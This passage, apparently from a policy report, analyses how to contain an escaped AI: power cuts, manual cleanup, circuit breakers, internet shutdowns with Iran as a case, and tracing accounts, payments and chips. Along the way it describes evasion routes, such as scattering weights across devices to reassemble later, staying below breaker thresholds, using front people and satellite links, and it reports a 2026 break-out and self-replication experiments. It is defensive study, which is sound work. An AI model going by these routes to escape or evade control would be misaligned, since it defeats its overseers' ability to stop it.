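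The gap would also slow an escaped AI. If staff carry a drive across once a day, the AI gets one chance a day to send or receive data. An AI on the isolated side that depended on a model outside would have to wait for a drive to bring back each answer.

A simpler failure is that a supposedly air-gapped system is still connected. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the July 2026 break-out partly to inadequate isolation of an environment that OpenAI had believed was sealed. Anyone relying on an air gap has to keep checking for forgotten cables and wireless cards.

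### Cutting the power

Cutting the power to a single computer is easy once someone has found it. A data centre has batteries and generators that take over when the grid supply fails, so its operator has to stop those too. Shutting down the building also cuts off service to all its other customers. Cloud software may restart an interrupted job at another site, in which case the provider would also have to block the AI's account.

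Gruetzemacher wants large power stations and grids to keep a physical shutdown mechanism that people control and hackers cannot bypass. Restarting would require two people to authenticate in person, so an AI that had deceived one employee would still need to deceive a second. A similar arrangement would make sense for data centres, and it is much cheaper to install before an emergency.

Cutting the power stops an AI from running, but its weights remain on the disks, and the computer may start it again when the power returns. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests that machines restart in a "safe mode" so that they can be checked. The AI might also have prepared for the shutdown. In one of Gruetzemacher's hypothetical scenarios, it splits its weights among many household devices and leaves a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their measures,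 the program reassembles the AI. A model scattered in this way would run very slowly.

### The labour of cleaning machines one by one

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. No attacker was involved, but the repair gives an idea of how much work it takes to deal with that many computers.

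The Star's *A medical drama unfolded at US hospital* (2024) gives one of the fullest accounts, from Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina. The update reached 40,000 of Duke's machines and crashed 22,000 of them. The disks were encrypted, so a technician had to go to each machine, unlock it, delete one file and restart it, which took five to eight minutes. Staff marked the most important machines with yellow sticky notes. More than 100 technicians started with those, aiming to get half the machines in each unit working. More than 300 people helped over the weekend, and nearly everything was running within 72 hours. Duke postponed about 20% of the first day's operations.

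At that rate, 40,000 machines take 3,300 to 5,300 hours, or 11 to 18 hours for each of 300 people. All 8.5 million machines would take roughly 700,000 to 1.1 million hours, or a year's work for 350 to 570 people. That total is too high for the actual outage, because some machines did not need a visit, but it is probably much too low for removing an escaped AI.

CrowdStrike found the cause within two hours, and the same fix worked everywhere. The crashed machines were easy to spot by their blue screens, they stayed repaired, and their owners were eager to have them back. By contrast, the owner of a computer that secretly runs an AI may see nothing wrong with it and be reluctant to let a stranger erase it. Technicians would probably have to wipe each machine and reinstall its software. At an hour per machine, 8.5 million machines would take 8.5 million hours of work.

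A hundred thousand technicians working 40-hour weeks could clean four million machines a week. If the AI was doubling weekly, it would take over another 8.5 million in the first week, and the technicians would fall behind. Manual cleaning could finish the job only after another measure had stopped the growth. Finding 100,000 technicians might also be difficult. CIO Dive reported during the outage that many businesses had cut their local support staff or hired firms that work remotely, and that the few people on site could not keep up.

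Toward the end of a recovery, it also gets hard to tell how much work is left. CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online* reports that more than 97% of sensors were back online after six days and about 99% after ten. But the number of machines that connect to CrowdStrike normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the company could no longer tell from this figure whether a missing machine was broken or switched off. In an AI outbreak, the surviving copies could be on the machines in that last 1%.

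### Automatic breakers and authorised escalation

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes according to the response they justify. Class 0 incidents justify closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and, at most, disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 incidents justify shutting down whole cloud regions, disrupting networks or disabling robots. Class 2 incidents justify shutting down power and production, which could deprive billions of people of medicine, food and water. A government should move to a higher class only when the harm from the AI is at least roughly as great as the harm the measures would do.

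The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is probably large. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI that survives the loss of one data centre will usually have spread across many, so shutting down two or three more would seldom be enough. Planners who had prepared only for a single building would then have to improvise a response across a whole country.

Who should start the measures depends on the cause of the loss of control. Some losses of control are accidents, for example when many AI agents react to one another faster than people can follow. For these, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people set up in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices collapse, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. Such an accident should end once the breaker separates the systems, because nothing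 is trying to get around it.

An AI that works against its pursuers can adapt to them. For such an AI, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps. Officials would authorise each step deliberately, with more senior people deciding on the harsher ones, and keep it in force until they had verified that the threat was gone. An automatic breaker is a weaker defence here because the AI could learn the threshold and stay below it, or trip the breaker on purpose to cause an outage.

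Responders may not know in the first hours which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher concedes that the framework does not explain how to tell. Waiting to find out could be dangerous, since an AI may copy itself before anyone can reach a minister. One reasonable answer is to sort the measures by how easily people can undo them. The utility could let an alarm cut off remote access automatically, since a false alarm would cause a few hours of inconvenience, but require a named person to order full isolation. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be catastrophic. A possible exception is an incident that has already taken away people's ability to act.

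Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to disconnect the system by default if they fail or an intruder tampers with them. For a water utility, this is safe only if the pumps can run without the connection. Otherwise, an attacker could stop the water by damaging a breaker.

### Hardening infrastructure in advance

Much of this work has to happen before an AI escapes, and people disagree about how much it could achieve. Supporters of hardening argue that it protects people even from an AI much cleverer than they are. Gruetzemacher, drawing on research at the think tank RAND, proposes defences based on physical and mathematical limits, such as a switch that no software can operate. The AI would then have to rely on methods that may fail or give it away, such as persuading an employee. Hardening also makes officials more willing to act, because they can order a shutdown without expecting it to kill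 people. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, also recommend analogue backups to limit the damage if a state loses control of an AI cyberweapon.

There is evidence that ordinary precautions help. Woodward and Rogoyski found that the AI-assisted hacking campaigns known so far had exploited familiar weaknesses such as missing updates and default passwords. They add that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning an advanced model. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australian government officials expect AI to cut the time an attack takes from days to hours, and are advising agencies to fix long-neglected basics in response.

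Critics answer that an attacker needs only one weakness that defenders have missed. Human hackers have already beaten many of the proposed safeguards, including air gaps, so it would be odd to rely on them against an AI that is better at hacking. Defenders may also struggle to keep up with the basics. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves warn that AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and note that the OpenAI models in July 2026 used a previously unknown flaw. Utilities also keep equipment for decades, and some of it no longer receives security updates.

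A simple calculation supports both arguments. Suppose an intruder has to get past three barriers to reach a utility's pumps, and has a 10% chance at each. If the barriers are independent, it succeeds at one utility in a thousand. An individual utility is fairly safe, but an AI that tries 10,000 of them will get into about ten. If all three barriers use the same firewall product, one flaw may open them all, and the number rises to about a thousand. Buying different products for different barriers could therefore matter as much as adding another barrier.

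Hardening is worthwhile if the aim is to limit harm, because ten damaged water supplies are far better than a thousand. It does much less to deprive an escaped AI of places to run, since the AI can use any poorly protected computer with a suitable processor. To keep it off all of them, defenders would need something close to the coverage thresholds for stopping an outbreak.

Spending on hardening is easier to justify than spending on most measures against escaped AI, because hardening has other uses. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that a utility that can run its critical services in isolation is also better prepared for storms and safety incidents. The main obstacles are likely to be old networks and a shortage of staff. A plant that has automated its valves may no longer employ enough people to turn them by hand for three months.

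## Shutting down parts of the internet

A utility can disconnect its own machines, but an escaped AI can keep spreading through organisations that stay online. A government might then consider cutting the connections between organisations, or between whole countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice. Vermeer told the news site Vox for *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people often "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work or cause as many problems as they solved.

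Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it threatens a catastrophe. The AI might also be able to survive without people to maintain its machines, which would make it far more capable than anything in the experiments so far. Vermeer considers three responses, none of which looks reliable: shutting down the internet, exploding nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, and releasing other AI programs to fight the first one.

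### Withdrawing the routes between networks

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems. An internet provider, a university or a cloud company typically runs at least one. Routers in these networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which IP addresses they can reach.

Suppose a hosting company in Frankfurt owns a block of addresses and buys its connection from two carriers. It announces the block to both carriers, and the announcement spreads from router to router until the whole internet has a path to the company. According to Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, when a network withdraws a route, a neighbour that was using it switches to another route if it has heard of one and announces the change. Otherwise, it passes the withdrawal on. So if one carrier withdraws its route to the company, traffic moves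 to the other. The company disappears from the internet only if both carriers withdraw their routes or it stops announcing its addresses.

A global shutdown would have to do this to everyone at once. The obvious starting point is the Tier 1 networks, the large carriers that can reach the entire internet through free agreements with one another. Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew all their routes together.

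Complete disconnection would require every other network to withdraw its routes too. Vermeer puts the total at about 200,000 networks, but counts from routing data are less than half that. In January 2026, Huston counted 77,900 networks using IPv4, the older and still dominant kind of internet address. The ISP Column (2025) gives 83,739 for IPv4 and the newer IPv6 together, and a routing report from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, gives 79,972. A government could not command even 80,000 networks. Most of them carry only their own traffic, but about 11,400 carry traffic for others. These matter more because an AI might use them to get around the missing Tier 1 networks.

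Vermeer lists three assumptions behind this option. First, the US government would have to take control of nearly all the Tier 1 networks at the same time, although many are probably foreign and nobody publishes an official list. Second, it would have to stop their routing quickly, even though monitoring systems at other networks would detect the disruption and might reverse it automatically. Third, the AI would have to be unable to set up fast routes through smaller networks. Vermeer finds this last assumption especially doubtful for a highly capable AI that already controls machines in many of those networks.

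One possible shortcut is to revoke the certificates that some networks use to check whether a route announcement is genuine. Five regional registries sit at the top of this system, and anyone who controlled their keys could revoke a carrier's certificates. Networks that follow a standard called BGPSec would then reject that carrier's routes, but hardly any networks follow it yet. In a 2022 survey of operators who had joined a routing-security initiative, and who were presumably more interested in routing security than most, only 15% had even reviewed or tested a trial version.

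### Switching off the root of the name system

The domain name system (DNS), which translates names into IP addresses, is much more centralised. When someone types example.org, their computer queries a lookup server, usually one run by their internet provider. If the lookup server has no stored answer, it queries a root server to find the directory for names ending in .org. That directory points it to the server for example.org, which supplies the address. The lookup server then stores the answers for next time.

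Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries, so Vermeer thinks this might be the easier way for the United States to disrupt the internet. But each "server" is really a set of copies in different places. The Internet Society, a non-profit, counts more than 1,900 copies in total, and the operators would have to stop them all.

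The effect would also come slowly. The root server operators say in their *FAQ* that fewer than 1% of lookups normally need a root server, because lookup servers store earlier answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. That may be a little early, since the operators say lookup servers can keep answers from the root for up to two days. If the stored answers were evenly spread in age, half would have expired after one day and all of them after two. Some network administrators also keep their own copy of the root file and could carry on longer. In the Palisade experiments, an AI needed an hour or less to break into a machine and set up a copy of itself there, so a two-day delay would give it plenty of time.

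The operators might refuse to take part. They have committed to serving every network and country equally, and according to their *FAQ*, requests to block some of them "may be politely declined or ignored". An American court order or emergency law would be harder to ignore, but it would not bind the three operators abroad.

Vermeer mainly doubts that an AI would need domain names at all. It could save the numerical addresses of its other copies in advance and contact them directly. People would suffer more, because they remember names rather than numbers. Current agents are probably more vulnerable than Vermeer's hypothetical AI, because they mostly use ordinary software that looks up names. For instance, some of the Palisade agents downloaded their weights from Hugging Face, which would normally fail without DNS. Switching off the DNS root might therefore do real damage to a less capable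 AI but barely slow a highly capable one. Governments are unlikely to break the internet for everyone just to stop a less capable AI.

### Unplugging exchange points and cables

Withdrawing routes and switching off domain names leaves the cables in place. An internet exchange point is a site where many networks plug into shared equipment and pass traffic directly to one another. Vermeer cites a count of more than 1,500 exchange points worldwide. Submarine cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents, and over 600 are in use or planned.

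Disconnecting all of this would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible in any useful time. But a few exchanges, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn in Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of the traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges, along with key groups of submarine cables, would probably disrupt "a significant majority of Internet traffic".

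This resembles the Code Red simulations, in which a few large providers mattered more than thousands of small ones. Vermeer's estimate does not come from a simulation, though, and some of the evidence is old. According to one source from 2016, 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, where Ashburn lies. Large technology companies have also built private links and submarine cables that bypass the public exchanges. These links, satellites and smaller exchanges could take over some of the lost traffic.

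Shutting down parts of the internet would work only if slow, roundabout connections were of little use to the AI, which is partly true. The 119-gigabyte Qwen model would take more than 26 hours to transfer at ten megabits per second, a modest speed for a home connection, compared with 16 minutes at one gigabit per second. Disabling the big exchanges could therefore greatly slow an AI that has to copy its weights to each new machine. Copies that already existed could still plan together, because a page of text takes only a few thousandths of a second to send even at the slower speed.

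### Nuclear pulses and hunter programs

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground and can destroy the electronics attached to them. Vermeer considered this method because it is one of very few ways a single country could quickly affect computers everywhere. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions, with pauses to let the atmosphere recover.

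The United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles, and the pulses would have to destroy the right equipment. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth, and many data centres may be as well shielded. The power grid is more exposed because long wires pick up more of the pulse. The explosions could therefore black out whole countries while much of the AI's hardware survived. Vermeer stresses that they must hurt the AI more than they hurt people's ability to fight it. Other nuclear powers would also have to not retaliate against what would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold.

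Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the escaped AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would break into infected machines and delete the escaped AI. Its makers could give it entire data centres to run on, a big advantage over a target that had to scavenge for computing power. But they might be unable to make it both strong enough to win and restricted enough to control. If they lost control of it, they would have a second escaped AI to deal with.

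Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by first releasing AI tools to hunt the escaped AI and then shutting down the internet to stop any surviving copies from spreading. The reverse order would make little sense, since the tools also need a network to reach the infected machines.

### National shutdowns in Egypt and Iran

Nobody has ever shut down the global internet, but governments have often disconnected their own countries. During the mass protests of January 2011, Egypt's government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, an analysis for the network-monitoring company Kentik, writes that Egypt became "completely unreachable" after its routes were withdrawn. Withdrawing routes works when one government can give orders to all the providers.

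Iran has the best-documented recent shutdowns. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) compares measurements from several monitoring groups and reviews the country's earlier blackouts. The table also includes the shutdown that began in late February.

| Start | Length | Main method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Withdrawing routes, with differences between providers | Near-total blackout, with some access to domestic services |
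| September 2022 | About 2 weeks, mostly at night | Switching off mobile networks | Fixed lines stayed connected |
| June 2025 | About 2 weeks | Filtering traffic at the national gateway | International traffic fell by about 90% |
| 8 January 2026 | About 10 days | Filtering, plus cuts to phones and the domestic network | Traffic fell almost to zero |
| 28 February 2026 | 88 days | Filtering | Traffic fell below 1% of normal |

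The Iranian state was unusually well placed to do this because it controls all the major telecom operators in one way or another, and the country's foreign traffic passes through two main gateways. On 8 January the state telecom company first withdrew its IPv6 routes, which affected less than 1% of the traffic. The main cut began at 16:30 UTC, and traffic had almost stopped a little over two hours later.

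About 98% of Iran's IPv4 routes stayed in place throughout the shutdown. The authorities instead filtered out traffic at the edge of the network, which according to Madory they did so that they could let selected users through. A country that withdraws its routes cannot make such exceptions. The data company IPinfo found that the number of Iranian addresses reachable from outside the country fell to about 0.5% of the previous week's level, and the number of visible networks fell from 488 to 47.

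A two-hour shutdown would be fast enough against many escaped AIs. An AI that doubled every hour would have about four times as many copies by the end, which would make containment harder but not hopeless. The harder problem for a global shutdown is that no government can give orders to all the networks involved, which would number roughly 160 times as many as IPinfo normally detects in Iran.

DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) explains that even in Iran, several bodies share decisions about internet access, including the National Security Council and the Supreme Council for Cyberspace. The government ordered the second blackout within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes on 28 February. Babel's *Iran begins restoring internet access after record 2093-hour blackout* reports that the National Security Council then tightened the restrictions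 and that President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered the reconnection in late May. Before the reconnection, the government had set up a crisis team under the vice president, partly to reduce the overlap between agencies.

### What got through

Both 2026 shutdowns let some traffic through. After January's cut, one monitoring group still got responses from about 3% of the usual addresses, though Aceto and colleagues note that some of this may be measurement error. Universities got their connection back for several hours on 9 January. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* (2026) reports that during the second shutdown the filter failed for about 40 minutes on 12 March, apparently by accident. Approved users also shared their access with others, and traffic dropped again in mid-March when the government reportedly cracked down on them.

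Leaks of this size do not matter much to a government that wants to stop crowds from organising, since 1% of normal traffic cannot serve 90 million people, but an AI could do a lot more with that 1%. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that people in Tehran at times paid about $7.50 for a gigabyte during the shutdown, compared with a normal price of about $2.25 for 30 gigabytes. This hundredfold increase put access out of reach for many families, but even at that price, someone could have brought in the 119-gigabyte Qwen model for about $900.

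Payments need far less data than that. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity fell to about 20% of its earlier level when the second shutdown began, then rose past 75% before the shutdown ended, even though internet traffic stayed below 1%. The figures do not show who made the payments, and ordinary households may still have had trouble accessing their money. But they suggest that an AI could keep paying for services with very little internet access.

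Satellite terminals are a worse gap because they bypass the national gateway altogether. According to AFP's *Iran hacking capability still a threat despite war damage* (2026), the security company Check Point saw attackers who used typical Iranian methods connect through Starlink, the American satellite service, a few days into the second shutdown. Another security firm expected the loss of connectivity to hamper Iran's hackers, and a third had seen only muted retaliation from groups linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The shutdown and the bombing of Iran's command structure may both have contributed to that, and their effects are hard to separate.

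Iran asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, to have Starlink disabled in Iran. The ITU's radio regulations board urged Norway, which is jointly responsible with the United States for Starlink's registration, to act at once. The board cannot enforce its decisions, and the service kept running. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that Iran's deputy communications minister said that month that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut off the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. The United States would have more influence over an American satellite company, but it would face the same problem with any foreign one.

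### The cost of disconnection

Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions*, citing Reuters, reports that an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day. Over 88 days, that is $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion. The daily loss is about 40 to 55 cents for each of the country's nearly 74 million internet users. But estimates differ widely, and Babel says only that the losses could exceed $6 million a day.

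The losses fell heavily on people with little money. Many traders who could not afford to rent a shop had been selling through Instagram and Telegram. An Iranian programmer quoted in Gulf Today's *Greetings after 88 days* (2026) said that these traders "lost everything during this blackout". In small towns and villages, women who sold dried fruit or handmade clothes online lost an income that many families relied on. Madory adds that people under bombardment could not find out whether their relatives were alive.

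A global shutdown would almost certainly cost more per person than Iran's. Iran has spent more than a decade building a national network meant to work without the outside world, and many of its people were already used to censorship and poor connections. Richer countries run more of their payments, factories and hospitals over the internet. Vermeer expects an unprepared shutdown to cause massive economic harm and, depending on its length, significant harm to people's well-being.

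### Cutting off the people who fight the outbreak

Iran has also used a shutdown as a defence against hackers, which is the closest real parallel to containing an escaped AI. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, a government spokeswoman said Iran had restricted the internet because of cyberattacks on infrastructure and banks, and because the enemy controlled many of its drones online, according to Security Affairs' *Iran confirmed it shut down internet to protect the country against cyberattacks*. It is unclear how many attacks this prevented.

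Isolation also made Iran's systems easier to attack. In January 2026, during the blackout, hackers broke into the satellite feed of Iranian state television. According to the radio station WHMI (2026), Alp Toker, who directs the monitoring group NetBlocks, could not tell how they had done it, but he blamed the country's digital isolation for its outdated systems and lack of security tools. Much of that isolation comes from sanctions and years of censorship, so a two-day shutdown would not have the same effect, though a long one might.

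People fighting an escaped AI would lose several things at once if the internet went down:

- They could not send out security updates, or a description of the AI's files that other networks could use to block it.
- Engineers who manage equipment from a distance would have to travel to it.
- Investigators could no longer search for infected machines across the network or watch for suspicious traffic.
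- Many telephone calls would fail too, because phone companies now carry much of their traffic over the same networks.

During a shutdown, a copy of the AI on a well-equipped machine would keep running. It could not reach other sites, but it could use whatever it had there. Vermeer emphasises that a shutdown can only contain the AI, and that people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet.

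There is still a strong argument for a shutdown: it might stop the growth. The 100,000 technicians who fell behind a weekly doubling could then clean all 8.5 million machines in just over two working weeks. But they would need to know which machines to visit, and they would have much less information about this with the network down. A two-week shutdown would also be of little use if responders spent the first week working out how to contact one another.

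To keep approved responders connected during a shutdown, a government could copy Iran's method of filtering traffic at a few gateways, which cuts off almost everyone else. Iran could do this because it already had the gateways and had used similar filters in June 2025. Most democracies have neither the gateways nor the filters, and many of their citizens would object if the government built them. An approved connection would also be the most valuable target for an AI to take over. Iranians with approved access shared it with people without it, and an AI that broke into an approved machine could share that machine's access without the owner's knowledge.

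Toker warned that restoring Iran's internet could take hours or days, and perhaps weeks in the provinces. If responders reconnected a region before removing every copy of the AI, the remaining copies could start to spread again. Responders would therefore have to reopen the network in stages and check each part first, and after a global shutdown they would have to do this in every country.

Smaller shutdowns avoid some of these problems. Vermeer argues that if governments and companies agreed on plans before a crisis, they could rely on fast local, regional and national measures instead of one drastic global act. A country that filtered its international traffic before the AI arrived could keep it out while people inside the country continued to communicate with each other. Individual organisations can do something similar on their own. From 11 January 2026, Pars Oil & Gas, an Iranian state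 company, withdrew its own BGP routes at about five every evening and announced them again at eight the next morning. Outsiders could then reach it over the internet for only nine hours a day, but an intruder could simply wait until the routes were back.

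## Tracing the accounts, money and hardware an AI uses

If responders know which account or machine an escaped AI is using, they can disable that account or machine without disconnecting everyone else. The search often starts with one suspicious event. Suppose a freight company finds that someone broke into its server at 03:12 and began copying a 119-gigabyte file onto it. The server's log gives the IP address the connection came from, and a public register shows that the address belongs to a cloud provider. Several organisations hold the records that link this address to a person and a physical machine.

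In the United States, the legal authority investigators need depends on the type of record. Prosecutors can usually demand basic records by subpoena, without asking a judge. More revealing records require a court order. Investigators generally need a search warrant to read someone's stored files, and a judge grants one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime.

| What investigators need | Who holds the record | How long US holders keep it | What releases it |
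|---|---|---|---|
| The attacking address and the time | The freight company | As long as it chooses | The company's consent |
| Which customer was using the address | The cloud or internet provider | No general legal minimum | Subpoena |
| What the customer's account did | The cloud provider | No general legal minimum | Court order, or a warrant for stored files |
| Who paid | A bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange | Usually five years | Subpoena |
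| Who the payer is | The same company, from its identity check | Five years after the account closes | Subpoena |
| Where the machine is | The cloud provider or the machine's owner | No general legal minimum | Court order, or a warrant to seize the machine |

The exact time matters because providers reassign IP addresses, and mobile networks often have many customers share one. If the freight company's clock is wrong, investigators may identify the wrong customer.

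Stopping this one copy takes much less work than the whole table suggests. The cloud provider can look up the account and suspend it under its terms of service, without getting a legal order or learning who the customer is. The customer's identity matters more afterwards, because an unidentified customer can open another account the same day.

Logs can be deleted before investigators request them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how long AI platforms keep the records they use to detect abuse. OpenAI keeps them for 30 days by default, but some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's cloud platform keeps them for 90 days by default and 60 days for certain powerful models. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, so a 30-day log typically leaves investigators less than three weeks. Investigators can require an American provider to preserve its records for 90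 days, and renew the request once, while they apply for the legal order needed to obtain them.

These platform logs help only if the escaped AI queries a model that a company hosts. An AI that runs its own weights on a rented machine leaves no such record. Investigators then have only the rental account's log-ins, the machines it started and the traffic it sent.

### Where the trail breaks

If the AI stole the cloud account, the name and bank card on it belong to a victim, and investigators have to start again from the address that logged in. That address may belong to another hijacked machine. If investigators have an 80% chance of getting past each machine, they have only a 33% chance of getting past five in a row.

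A front person, who opens accounts in their own name for someone else, is a different problem because the documents are real and every check succeeds. North Korea's use of stolen American identities to get its workers remote jobs is a close precedent. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. Chapman kept the companies' laptops at home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. An escaped AI could hire someone for a similar role or trick them into it. Investigators could at least question that person, who could also close the accounts.

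Getting records from a foreign provider can be slow, because a traditional request for evidence from one government to another often takes months. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order records directly from a provider in another. The provider has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. The Palisade copies spread to three more countries in under three hours, so an AI could make several more copies before even the emergency deadline passed.

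### Identity checks for rented computing

In a know-your-customer check, a provider verifies who a customer is before serving them. Banks have had to do this for decades, and several governments and researchers want to require it of cloud providers too.

The main American proposal began in January 2021, when the White House ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules against foreign hackers who rent American computers for their attacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposed rules in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify their foreign customers and record their names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they connected from. One file would then have held much of what investigators otherwise have to collect from several companies. Providers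 would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking.

The proposal has not become law. AGORA, a database of AI policy, listed it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, and no final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order, which was the basis for part of the proposal.

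Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have had large gaps as a containment measure. It covered only foreign customers, so an AI with a convincing American identity could have avoided the full check. It would also have missed an AI that took over an existing customer's machine. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws in the plan would make it ineffective. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also cites the foundation's objection that cloud identity checks conflict with other rules, such as privacy rules.

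Customers can also spread their work around. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), someone whom one provider turns away can split the work across several others, or move it to another country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore recommends that providers share information. Each would add up a customer's total computing with the formula

computing used = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of processors

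and report the totals to the government or an auditor twice a year.

This would help against a company that secretly trains a huge model, but it would do little to detect an escaped AI. Two H100s, Nvidia's widely used data-centre processors, each have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 30% utilisation for six months, they would together perform about 10²² operations. The revoked Biden order set its reporting threshold for training a model at 10²⁶, ten thousand times as many. A report every six months would also come far too late for an AI that copies itself in an hour.

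A rule aimed at escaped AI would have to cover people who rent one or two processors. A check that costs a few dollars hardly matters if the customer spends thousands, but it could wipe out the profit on an afternoon's rental. Providers could instead let new customers start with little computing power and verify them before they rent more. An AI with many accounts could still gather a useful amount of computing power, unless the providers noticed that the accounts were connected.

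The United States has adopted a rule on rented computing, but its aim is to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting advanced chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send such chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

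Data centres therefore have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their larger customers. But the rule applies only above 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The mid-sized Qwen model in the Palisade experiments ran on two processors, far below the threshold.

### Payments, paid work and credentials for agents

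In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, suggest that cloud providers, online financial services and freelance platforms such as Upwork could verify either a customer's identity or that the customer is human. These checks are meant to slow an escaped AI's spread by making it harder for the AI to earn money and buy computing power, even if nobody knows where it is running.

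Payment companies are the furthest along, because many of them already have to identify their customers. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, proposed extending this requirement to stablecoin issuers in its June 2026 *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*. Stablecoins are digital tokens that normally keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. An issuer can identify the people who buy tokens from it directly, but the tokens may then pass through many private wallets. The issuer can often freeze tokens without knowing who holds them, which could stop an AI's payments quickly, but bitcoin has no issuer that could do this.

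Running a small model costs no more than a start-up's ordinary cloud bill, so the payments would not stand out. An investigator would have to look for a pattern, such as many new customers funded from one wallet.

An AI could use freelance platforms to earn money and to hire people for tasks it cannot do. An identity check at sign-up does not show who later does the work. The platform could repeat the check at random times, but a person fronting for the AI can appear on a video call and then hand the work back to it. Repeated checks would still tie each account to a person's time and willingness to take the risk, which makes a thousand accounts much harder to run than one.

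Another approach is to give lawful AI agents their own identities. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents that take economically significant actions be registered as "A-corps", a legal identity for the agent. They would have to show credentials when they did business, and companies would have to verify them. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

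Registration would help investigators deal with ordinary agents. If a registered shopping agent started attacking websites, they could look up who was responsible for it. But an escaped AI would have good reason not to register, and it could pose as a human customer, who under this proposal would face no more checks than today. The credentials would expose it only if companies could tell that an unregistered customer was an AI. To do that, they would have to check humans too, which would reduce anonymity. An escaped AI could also break into a registered agent's system and use its credentials.

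### Locating the chips

Governments could instead track the hardware. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to know reliably where high-end AI chips are, by monitoring shipments and building location checks into the chips. They consider adding these checks a well-defined technical problem, but they list validating customers' identities among the "wicked" problems, which have no final solution because people keep adapting.

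The favoured technique for locating a chip measures how long it takes to reply to a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place sends a "ping" and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. To make it seem nearer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and reply from another machine close to the server.

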